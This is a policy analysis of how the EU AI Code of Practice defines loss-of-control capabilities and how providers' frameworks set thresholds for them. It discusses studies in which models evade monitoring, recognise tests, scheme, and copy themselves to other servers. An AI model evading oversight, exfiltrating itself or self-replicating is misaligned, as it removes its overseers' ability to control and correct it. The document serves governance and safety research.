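M is misaligned motive, such as a tendency to seek power. C is harmful capability, the average of scores for autonomy, cyber skills and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. E is the ability to avoid monitoring, which includes situational awareness. The researchers multiply the factors because they assume loss of control requires all three, so a model that scores near zero on any one gets a low overall score.

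Thirteen models went through 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 variations of each, to test whether the score predicts their behavior. A model failed a case if it took the harmful action and a second model, GPT-4.1, did not notice. The correlation between the models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

This is a strong result, but it is based on only 13 models, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation in failure rates. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what a particular model will do in a particular situation.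 Providers would need to make such predictions too, because the Code requires them to analyse particular scenarios.

### What the score measures as autonomy

Huang and colleagues measure autonomy as the average score on two tests. One has 35 tasks covering separate steps of self-replication, such as finding model weights and copying files to another machine. The other, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real software problems. The average mixes items 5 and 10 of the Code, and only the software problems involve planning. A provider therefore could not use it to report on item 5, item 10 or planning separately.

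Autonomy also has a small effect on the overall score. Suppose Aldermoor's agent scores 0.4 for motive and 0.4 for avoiding monitoring. It scores 0.3 for autonomy, 0.5 for cyber skills and 0.7 for weapons knowledge, so its average for the three capabilities is 0.5. Its overall score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.08. If its autonomy score doubles to 0.6, the average rises to 0.6 and the overall score rises by only a fifth, to 0.096.

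The results suggest that autonomy is worth measuring. The models had similar weapons knowledge but differed much more in autonomy. However, capability alone did not explain the failures. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their capability scores were similar. This supports the Code's distinction between capabilities and propensities.

The 0.84 correlation is for the whole score, so it is not evidence that the autonomy measure alone predicts failures. The evidence about motives is stronger because the researchers changed them. When they trained one Qwen model to reduce its worst-scoring motives, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. They did not try reducing capabilities, since a less capable model would also be less useful.

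### What a simulation cannot show

Some of the scenarios pushed the models towards harm. In one, the model's standing instructions were to keep a hidden copy of malicious code before deleting the original. Failing such a test may show only that the model follows bad instructions, not that it would do the same without them.

The score and the simulations also overlap. The same researchers designed both, and they built each scenario around one motive, one capability and one way of avoiding monitoring from their list of 13 aspects, so some correlation is unsurprising. The check would be tougher if another group designed the scenarios without knowing the scores.

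The models may also have realised that they were in a simulation. They averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, far above their scores for acting against oversight, which were around 0.2 on two of the measures.

The most basic problem is that there are no real cases of lasting loss of control to compare with the simulations. Huang and colleagues accept this and point out that such a case would be fully observable only after containment had failed. A 32% failure rate in their scenarios therefore can't be treated as an estimate of any real-world probability.

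In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Overall, they judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it.

That judgement was based on evidence from before December 2025, some of which is now outdated. For example, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", which is hard to reconcile with METR's November results. They also wrote that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which the 2026 replication experiments did not test.

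They are also still right that loss of control would require a model to use several capabilities together, over a long period and in real conditions, and that researchers do not yet understand how the capabilities interact. Multiplying three averages is a reasonable first attempt to model the interaction, but it assumes a very simple one.

### What this means for the Code's standard of rigour

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity will be the hardest to achieve, since none of the evidence in the review of 19 studies received a "reasonable" score for it. If the AI Office demanded strong external validity for loss of control, probably no signatory could demonstrate it using published methods.

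*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* argues that it may never be possible to gather empirical evidence responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-replicating model onto the internet to measure how far it spreads. The paper suggests that regulators adjust how much evidence they expect for different kinds of risk, because loss of control will tend to look less well supported than simpler risks even when the danger is similar.

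This is sensible, as long as weaker evidence leads to more caution. If a provider cannot test in realistic conditions, the AI Office could reasonably ask it to describe how its test differs from real use and to choose a larger safety margin.

Construct and content validity are not among the three requirements. A provider could run a coding benchmark many times, get an accurate and reproducible score, and present it as a measure of long-horizon planning. The AI Office might object that a score that measures the wrong thing is not accurate, but it would first have to define planning. Until it does, a Model Report would be much easier to judge if the provider gave its own definition of each capability and listed the parts its tests left out.

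Such a list matters most when a provider relies on a low score, because the model might have succeeded by an easier route that the test did not include.

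## How have providers defined and limited the terms in their own frameworks?

None of the largest providers has published a separate threshold for long-horizon planning or self-replication. Microsoft grades autonomy separately, and Google DeepMind has a level that combines situational awareness with stealth. Otherwise, companies include the four capabilities in broader risk levels or set thresholds for automated AI research instead.

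### Which documents the companies use

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a document for regulators, separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is a public summary of the Framework the Code requires. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and describes it as a system of tiers for several risks, including sabotage and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's most detailed public reasoning about thresholds is in its voluntary policy.

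Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI each use one document for all purposes. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cites the Code in its change log as one reason for the February update, which added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks. xAI (2026) adopted the Code's four specified risks in a framework that took effect on 30 June.

For Amazon and Meta, the table below relies on a survey that METR updated in December 2025. Meta declined to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). Mistral signed the whole Code but is not among the 12 companies whose published policies METR found. Mistral may still have a Framework, because signatories send the full document to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary. For the same reason, a threshold missing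 from a public document may exist in a confidential one.

| Company | Operating autonomously | Long-horizon planning | Self-reasoning | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of three loss-of-control tiers | An example in the top tier | Part of the lowest and top tiers | Partly covered by an example in the top tier |
| Anthropic (voluntary policy) | Part of a threshold for misaligned AI | None | None | None |
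| Google DeepMind | None | None | Part of a level for stealth and situational awareness | None |
| Microsoft | Own scale with four levels | Used only for screening | None | None |
| xAI | None | None | None | Treated as a use of cyber skills |
| Amazon | Only automated AI research | None | None | None |
| Meta | None | None | None | None |

### OpenAI's combined tiers

OpenAI comes closest to covering all four capabilities, but it does not separate them.

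| Tier | Ability to do long tasks | Awareness and deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes multi-step tasks, but below expert level | Shows basic situational awareness when testers elicit it; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection by several methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
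| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods | Has "nuanced" situational awareness; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI does not explain how to classify a model whose abilities in autonomous work and deception fall in different tiers. Suppose the fictional company Aldermoor's agent can complete large software projects as well as an expert, but monitoring always catches it when testers tell it to hide a flaw. It would be in Tier 2 for autonomous work and Tier 1 for deception. If a model must meet both parts of a tier to be placed in it, the agent stays in Tier 1 however well it works alone.

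The ability to recognise tests also fits the tiers awkwardly. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 is a model that can understand it is being evaluated "if prompted". Tier 2 does not mention situational awareness. A model that spots most tests without prompting therefore goes beyond the Tier 1 example, but that ability alone would not put it in Tier 2.

Planning and replication appear only in the examples for Tier 3. One example is a model that avoids detection while carrying out detailed, multi-step plans. Another is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". The second example covers acquiring resources and persistence, but a model that could only copy itself would not meet it.

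OpenAI also changed the Code's list of factors that may lead to loss of control. Its version keeps misalignment, deception and self-improvement, which it mentions twice. It omits self-reasoning, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The reason is unclear, especially since OpenAI uses situational awareness in the tiers.

OpenAI places a model in a tier by running proxy tests with preset score levels, then considering other evidence such as expert red-teaming. It does not name the tests for loss of control. If the remaining risk is too high, it adds safeguards before deployment, but the summary does not link particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI calls all the loss-of-control tiers except those for self-improvement "exploratory" and expects that they may change substantially.

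OpenAI at least has a cautious rule for doubtful cases, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not exclude the possibility, even without direct evidence. In 2026, for example, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a new model.

### Microsoft's scale for autonomy

Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy" separately from loss of control and defines it as the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously.

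| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks that take a few hours, with human help when complex errors occur or the environment changes |
| High | A range of general tasks that take multiple days, correcting complex errors itself; or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
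| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

This is the clearest published threshold for item 5 of the Code, but it doesn't specify a success rate. Aldermoor's agent has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. It could therefore be near the High level if Microsoft accepted a 50% success rate, but would fit Medium if it required 80%. Even completing two-day software tasks would not show that the agent could do "a range" of general tasks.

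The scale also partly covers planning, because a model must correct complex errors by itself to reach the first version of High. This is close to the ability to adapt a plan, which Shevlane and colleagues included in their 2023 description of long-horizon planning. But Microsoft does not grade planning separately. It uses benchmarks for "autonomy, planning, and tool use" only in its initial screening for models that need a deeper assessment.

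In the deeper assessment, Microsoft's testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. A High or Critical rating leads to further review and safeguards. Microsoft then tests the model again to check that its rating has fallen to Medium or Low, and pauses development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

This procedure makes sense for weapons knowledge, which a company can train a model not to share. It is harder to apply to autonomy, because a model that can do several days' work will probably still be able to after Microsoft adds monitoring. Customers also want this ability, so Microsoft would have to either disable it or accept that safeguards can lower the risk without lowering the capability.

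Microsoft has no tiers for loss of control. It says it is still researching how to test for this risk before deployment and how to set criteria for accepting it. The Code requires measurable tiers for loss of control, so Microsoft would need to add them to the version it sends to the AI Office.

### How two companies test for self-reasoning

Google DeepMind has changed its approach to self-reasoning several times. Its first framework, from May 2024, had a domain called "Autonomy" (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). A later version had exploratory warning levels for "instrumental reasoning", which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains as the point when a model starts to think deceptively. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still called the company's approach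 to misalignment exploratory.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, has no autonomy domain and treats "agency" as a general ability to consider in every risk assessment. But it adds "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

A model reaches this level if its situational awareness and stealth are good enough that, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

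Google's level is more demanding than item 8 of the Code, because the model must also use what it knows and be stealthy. In the study by Li and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from real use better than chance, so it had some of the ability in item 8, but that result alone would not place it at Google's level.

The company's researchers have published tests for these two abilities. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) describes five tests of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and 11 tests of whether it can reason about itself, its environment and its deployment in order to reach a goal. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. None of the models they tested showed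 a concerning level of either ability.

The most important evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came from Apollo Research, which found that the model mentioned tests so often that its low rate of misbehaviour proved little.

| | Google DeepMind's tests | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers looked for | Whether a model can use facts about itself and evade oversight | Whether the model misbehaves, and whether it mentions being tested |
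| Result | Low ability | Low misbehaviour, frequent mentions of tests |
| Conclusion | Severe harm from scheming is very unlikely | The low misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety |

The two conclusions are compatible, because the tests measured different things in models of different ages, but a provider would respond to them differently. After the first result, it could argue that the model is not capable enough to need further safeguards against scheming. After the second, it would need better tests, access to the model's internal signals or safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned.

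Google's argument is the stronger if it holds, because it does not depend on the model's intentions. However, it assumes the model is not deliberately failing the tests.

Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk use inside the company. It adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if the risk would be unacceptable without them. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities the risk depends on.

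*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but calls this one "notably vague". The reviewer mainly objects that Google does not make clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Phuong and colleagues' tests are obvious candidates, but the framework does not name them.

Anthropic treats the same subject as a matter of behaviour. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers situational awareness, deliberate underperformance and self-exfiltration in the alignment assessment. Neither situational awareness nor self-exfiltration had a capability threshold that would automatically lead to new safeguards.

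### What happened to self-replication

Autonomous replication was one of the original reasons for company safety frameworks, but only one of the 12 companies in METR's December 2025 survey, the coding start-up Magic, listed it as a separate threat.

xAI gives the most explicit reason for leaving it out. In its framework, xAI argues that many loss-of-control scenarios assume skills it already tracks under malicious use, and gives the example of cyber skills that would let a model "surreptitiously replicate across servers". On this view, tests of cyber skills are enough to reveal the danger.

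Palisade's replication experiments are evidence against this, because Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor broke into servers about equally often but differed greatly in how often they produced a working copy. A company that measured only break-ins would have missed that difference. Cyber tests would also be a poor guide to Aldermoor's theft scenario, in which the model does not have to break into anything.

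xAI's framework has also become less specific about loss of control. In August 2025 the company had a numerical limit for it, based on a test of honesty, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records. Even that measured a propensity and not a capability. In its next version, xAI (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds". The June 2026 text on loss of control has no number and names no benchmark, although it does promise simulated deployments and behavioural tests.

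In the same document, xAI says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. That sentence and the one before it in xAI's document appear word for word in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier. OpenAI's framework describes its tiers for loss of control, but xAI's passages on that risk do not describe any.

Some protection against replication does not depend on thresholds. Google points out that its security measures against theft also help stop a model from exfiltrating itself. These measures are useful for a company that keeps its weights private, but they would not show how well a stolen model could replicate.

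### Automated AI research as a substitute

Six of the 12 companies in METR's survey had a threat category for automated AI research or self-improvement: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. This category corresponds to item 11 of the Code and to the self-improvement part of item 10. The companies' thresholds vary widely.

| Company and level | When a model reaches it | What follows |
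|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before deployment, security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Among other routes, AI progress becomes five times as fast for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strong security and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
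| Google DeepMind, automation | It can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Exceptional security and a safety case |
| Anthropic | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Security research projects, logs of all critical AI development, and a risk report with outside review |

The wording of OpenAI's High level comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* discusses. The first models OpenAI assessed under the current version, o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, did not reach the High level. That finding is far too old to be evidence about today's models.

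Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, defines its second route as a doubling in the speed of AI progress, where automation plausibly caused much of the change. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, together they give a ninefold improvement in one year and an 81-fold improvement in two. Progress has doubled in speed if the 81-fold improvement takes only one year.

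As Anthropic notes, this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. A company whose researchers work twice as fast could therefore still be well below the threshold.

Automated research is an important capability, but it does not cover the other four. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, copied itself in some of Palisade's runs. A model that small is presumably far from able to replace a research team, so applying the thresholds in the table would not have identified it as a replication risk.

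Anthropic's other relevant threshold is broader. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The first two conditions depend on how people use the model, so in the Code's terms the threshold combines a capability with affordances.

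Anthropic does not specify a test for this threshold. It will report on its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects early arguments to rely mainly on what the models cannot do.

### METR's example framework

In August 2025, METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a public-domain template that companies could adapt for the Code. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with the Code and was not necessarily an ideal framework. In November 2025, METR strengthened the disclaimers and added references to California's law.

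The example has two tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the first if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. A model reaches the second if it could sabotage critical work inside an AI company, for instance by helping itself escape or by setting up hidden copies with access to computing power.

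The first tier is much easier to measure than the companies' own thresholds, but the best models have probably already passed it. In METR's November 2026 measurements, they completed tasks that take people about a week. A company that had adopted the example unchanged would now need a higher tier, because the Code requires at least one tier that its model has not reached.

METR includes planning in its sabotage tier, writing that strategic sabotage probably requires "high reliability at long-horizon projects". But the example's list of capabilities to consider omits planning, even though METR measures AI performance on long tasks. The list includes autonomy and self-replication, and uses "self-awareness" where the Code has self-reasoning.

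### Why the companies keep their thresholds narrow

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Capabilities that fail any of these conditions can become "research categories". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication among these categories, so OpenAI considered two of the Code's four capabilities and decided not to give them thresholds.

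Microsoft likewise concentrates on capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research. xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". These judgements have been harder to defend since the replication experiments of 2026. Researchers can measure whether a model can set up a copy of itself, even though how it might escape is still speculative.

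Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its critical levels at the minimum capabilities each would require, so a skill that is harmless alone does not need its own level. This is a fair argument against a threshold for planning, since nearly every useful agent can plan to some degree. It is weaker for replication, which could make an otherwise containable failure last.

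Anthropic's main stated reason is that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for well-argued cases instead. It focuses on AI research because current systems are likely to be good at it, it is easier to assess than research in other fields, and rapid progress there could bring on all the other threats. Anthropic also argues that one company cannot keep the whole industry safe, so it no longer promises to follow its most ambitious recommendations on its own.

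GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version that made this change, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company would not keep. But it expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Other critics think that the thresholds companies do have are too loose. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three objections to the Critical level:

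- It comes too late. For example, seven months at five times the normal speed would already have produced 35 months' worth of progress.
- OpenAI judges it alone. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator.
- OpenAI does not define a "generational" improvement or specify how many months "several" means.

The first objection applies only to the route based on past progress, and OpenAI could act earlier on other evidence. The third objection is harder to answer because two people with the same data could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

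The critic proposes that an independent body call a halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. If METR's horizon of roughly one working week kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach that limit in about 11 months. This limit would be far easier to check than OpenAI's wording, although timing people on two-month tasks would be very hard.

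## Are the terms precise enough to support legal obligations?

EU law allows fairly vague terms, even in rules that carry fines, as long as people can work out what the rules require. By this standard, the four terms are probably precise enough to prompt a provider's own investigation, but they would be a much weaker basis for a fine that depended on whether a particular model can "self-replicate" or plan over a "long horizon".

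### What EU law demands

The principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise, and their application to be foreseeable, especially when they can have adverse consequences for people. Article 49(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires criminal law to clearly define offences and their penalties.

In the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-590/24 / Judgment* (2026), the Court of Justice states that a law is clear enough if people can tell from its wording and, if necessary, from the courts' interpretations of it, which acts or omissions would make them liable. The Court accepts that general categories often leave "grey areas at the fringes of a definition", provided the rule is clear in the large majority of cases. Authorities may have some discretion, and courts may clarify a rule gradually if their interpretations are reasonably foreseeable.

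The case came from Slovakia, where certain companies that deal with the public sector must join a register through an authorised person. Slovak law disqualifies anyone whose relationship with the company could cast doubt on their impartiality, "in particular" because of personal or financial ties, and gives no further criteria. The fine can equal the whole economic benefit the company gained from the public sector. The Court considered the wording clear enough, subject to the Slovak court's checks, but objected to a fine set without regard to the circumstances of the breach.

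Article 49 may not apply to fines under the AI Act. Courts decide whether a penalty is criminal by looking at how the law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. The Slovak law did not call its fines criminal either, yet the Court indicated that they were. A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover could well lead to the same conclusion. Article 101 of the Act also requires an infringement to be intentional or negligent before the Commission can fine the provider, and a company is hardly negligent if it fails to follow a reading that nobody could have expected.

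Because the Code is voluntary, any fine would have to be based on a breach of the Act itself, probably of the Article 55 duty to assess systemic risks and their sources. The four terms would be evidence of what a careful provider should have examined. The requirement of foreseeability therefore applies to Article 55, including any use the Commission makes of the Code to interpret it.

### Four tests for each term

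A term can be precise in some ways and vague in others. The table shows whether each term has a boundary (what counts and what doesn't), a measure (a way to tell more from less), a threshold (a level that triggers a consequence) and a result that an outsider could check.

| Term | Boundary | Measure | Threshold | Checkable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Weak: the Act links autonomy to independence from people, but sets no useful minimum | Partial: how much help the model needs on a chosen set of tasks | None | Partly: outsiders can repeat a test, but the result depends on the software around the model |
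| Long-horizon planning | Weak: "long" has no length, and the item also covers forecasting and strategising | Partial: time horizons measure the length of tasks, not the planning in them | None | Partly: outsiders can check time horizons, but no standard test isolates planning |
| Self-reasoning | Mixed: fairly clear for recognising tests, loose for the rest | Partial: researchers can score how well a model recognises tests | None | Partly: a model could hide the ability |
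| Self-replication | Clear at the core, unclear at the edges | Good: the share of runs that produce a working copy | None | Yes: testers can see whether a copy is running |

Self-replication is the most precise of the four terms because researchers can observe whether a copy is running, although they disagree about what the model must copy and how long the copy must last.

Even specialists read "autonomy" differently. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), an article on systemic risk in the AI Act, explains the Act's phrase "autonomy and scalability" as a model's ability to perform new tasks without extra training and its potential to work with other tools. This explanation does not mention human involvement, the main element of autonomy in recital 12. Carey may have merged the phrase with neighbouring criteria in Annex XIII, but a company's lawyers could easily do the same.

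The missing thresholds are a problem under the Court's test because many of the models that matter most are now in the grey area, which is no longer just at the fringes. In 2023, hardly any model could set up a working copy of itself, so nearly every case was clear. By 2026, several could do so if they had the files and access to a poorly defended machine, but the published start-to-finish experiments had not shown a model taking its own weights out of secure storage.

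### The case that the terms are too vague

The Code's glossary defines ordinary words such as "process", "resolved" and "use", but not autonomy, long-horizon planning, self-reasoning or self-replication.

Items 7 and 10 also combine several abilities. A model that can only edit its own configuration file arguably meets item 10 as fully as one that can copy itself across a network, so the AI Office learns little from a report that a model meets item 10.

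The Code's rules of interpretation make the meaning of its terms less predictable. In the recitals, Samwald and colleagues call for "purposive interpretation" to keep the chapter effective as AI develops. A definition that is reasonable one year may therefore be too narrow the next, although the text has not changed. The recitals also contain a precautionary principle, which favours broad readings when the science is incomplete, and a principle of proportionality, which favours less scrutiny of smaller risks. They do not specify which should prevail when a provider is unsure whether a weak form of self-reasoning counts.

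It is also unclear whether providers must consider every item, because the Code calls the list "non-exhaustive, potential" but introduces it with "include", which the glossary uses for a required minimum. The best reading is probably that "include" requires a provider to consider all 14 capabilities, while "potential" allows it to conclude that some create no risk in its model. However, a provider could object that Measure 2.1 mentions sources only as an example of the characteristics providers should analyse.

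Carey argues more broadly that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about AI instead of resolving it. In Carey's account, legislators did not know which harms advanced models would cause, so they used "systemic risk" as a placeholder. They left the details to a code of practice, which the model companies helped to shape, and to the companies' own risk assessments. Carey expects the companies to concentrate on risks they can quantify by technical means. Companies have published thresholds for automated AI research, but many have none for planning or self-replication, which partly fits this prediction.

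Carey criticises the concept of systemic risk, not the four terms, and discusses the Code's third draft rather than the final text. Carey objected that the third draft had demoted risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration", but this example is out of date because the final text makes them one of five types of risk that every signatory must use when drawing up its own list. Carey's point about delegation still applies, because the final Code lets providers decide what the four terms mean and where to set the thresholds.

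*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a similar problem in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Critics of that law accept that its open-ended list of systemic risks provides flexibility, but warn that it leaves the meaning of "systemic risk" open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The paper also discusses a "convergence problem" that other researchers have identified. Computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model a systemic risk legitimately and get incompatible results, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose between them. For example, the self-replication tests of early 2025 seemed to contradict each other because they measured different things.

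Industry has also objected to vagueness, but mostly in other parts of the Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the systemic risks on the Code's mandatory list must be "specific, clear, and assessable at model level". It proposes removing harmful manipulation from that list because it depends heavily on the product built around a model. It also warns that compulsory external testing "creates legal uncertainty" while there are few qualified testers and no settled standards for judging them.

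The final Code kept harmful manipulation and, with some exceptions, external testing. The paper does not mention the four capabilities, but its argument about manipulation also applies to autonomy, because the software around a model affects how long it can work alone. Model providers have an interest in a shorter list. But the paper also opposes detailed requirements for evaluators' qualifications, so it partly objects that the draft was too specific.

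### The case that they are precise enough

Defenders of the Code can reply that a term needs less precision when it only identifies something to investigate. A law that banned "self-replicating models" would need an exact definition, because a company whose model met it would be breaking the law. Under the Code, signatories must investigate self-replication, but they may still sell a model that can do it.

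A tax case from 2024 supports this distinction. The EU directive DAC6 requires advisers to report cross-border arrangements that might serve aggressive tax planning. Advisers who failed to report could face administrative fines, according to Lexgo's *The European Court of Justice rules on the validity of DAC6*. Associations of lawyers and tax advisers challenged the directive in Belgium, claiming that terms such as "arrangement", "intermediary" and "participant" were too imprecise. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) states that the terms were precise enough for the directive to remain valid, under both legal certainty and the stricter principle for criminal matters.

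*CJEU upholds the validity of various DAC6 provisions*, by the accounting firm BDO, reports that the Court agreed some terms were broad but found that none made it impossible or unreasonably difficult to know when the duty to report applied. Wahl (2024), in *ECJ Ruled on Reporting Obligations for Aggressive Tax Planning*, calls the system a kind of "paradigm shift" in which legislators no longer define aggressive tax planning but have private parties report signs of it so that the authorities can close loopholes. The Code similarly has providers report on possible sources of danger before anyone has agreed exactly where the danger lies.

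DAC6 is only a partial parallel because it has "hallmarks", specific features that make an arrangement reportable, and the Code has nothing as detailed for the four capabilities. The Slovak case is only a partial parallel for the same reason. The Court relied on the law's reference to personal and financial ties, whereas the Code gives examples for only one of the four terms, self-reasoning. The Court also allowed the Slovak courts to use existing case law on the impartiality of judges, but there is no comparable body of law on what it means for a model to reason about itself.

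Another argument for open terms is that fixed definitions would age quickly. If the drafters had defined long-horizon planning in July 2025 as completing tasks that take an expert eight hours, the best models would have passed that level well before METR's measurements of November 2026. Carey gives an older example. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to protect smaller fish, but scientists later found that catching the larger ones removed the stock most likely to produce large fish in future. Carey uses this to show how law depends on unsettled science, but it also shows the risk of writing current science into a rule.

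This argument is stronger against fixed thresholds than against definitions. The number of hours that counts as "long" may need frequent changes, but a definition of self-replication that requires the replica to keep working when the original stops would have worked as well in 2023 as in 2026. The drafters could have defined each capability without fixing the level at which it becomes a concern.

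Open terms are common elsewhere in EU law. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Digital Services Act names four categories of systemic risk without defining the concept. Hacker and colleagues think it still identifies such risks better than the AI Act, which has a formal definition.

The EU's General Court has rejected one legal-certainty challenge to the Digital Services Act. The online fashion shop Zalando contested its classification as a very large platform, which applies at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando counted about 30 million. Only people who had seen offers from outside sellers were relevant to the threshold, but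 Zalando could not separate them from its other visitors, so the Court let the Commission count everyone.

This ruling offers the Code only limited support, because it concerned a numerical threshold rather than the duty to assess systemic risks. Even with a number in the rule, Zalando called for "clearer, less ambiguous definitions" after the ruling and said it would appeal, Courthouse News reported. The case also suggests that a company may not benefit from failing to measure something. A provider that never tests whether its model can replicate itself could struggle to object if the Commission assumes the model can.

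### What can a regulator enforce if providers write the thresholds?

The main defence of the vague terms is that providers must turn them into measurable tiers. This makes the rules more predictable for a provider, because it knows its own thresholds, but it could also let the provider choose thresholds it is sure to meet.

The AI Office can enforce the formal requirements fairly easily. If a Framework has no tier for loss of control, or a tier that nobody could measure, the provider has plainly not done what it agreed to. The same is true if a provider sets a limit of 10%, measures 14% and proceeds without responding to the result.

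The Code also makes it harder for a provider to change a threshold without the AI Office noticing. Signatories must record how and why they change their Framework and send the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming it. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If a provider forecasts in January that it will pass a tier by the summer, then doubles the threshold for that tier in May, the AI Office will have both the forecast and the revised Framework.

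The AI Office would find it much harder to object to a threshold that a provider applies consistently but sets too high. Suppose a provider treats self-replication as serious only when its model succeeds in 80% of attempts. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could argue that 80% is unsuitable because an agent that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. But it could not point to a correct figure, and the provider might plausibly cite its safeguards in reply.

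Comparison with other companies would help only up to a point, because best practice is what providers accept, and it would stay low if they all set lax standards. But for model evaluation, risk modelling and some other tasks, the Code requires the state of the art, so independent researchers can raise the standard for testing without the companies' agreement. A provider that tested only separate steps of replication in 2026 would have to explain why it ignored published experiments that ran the whole process.

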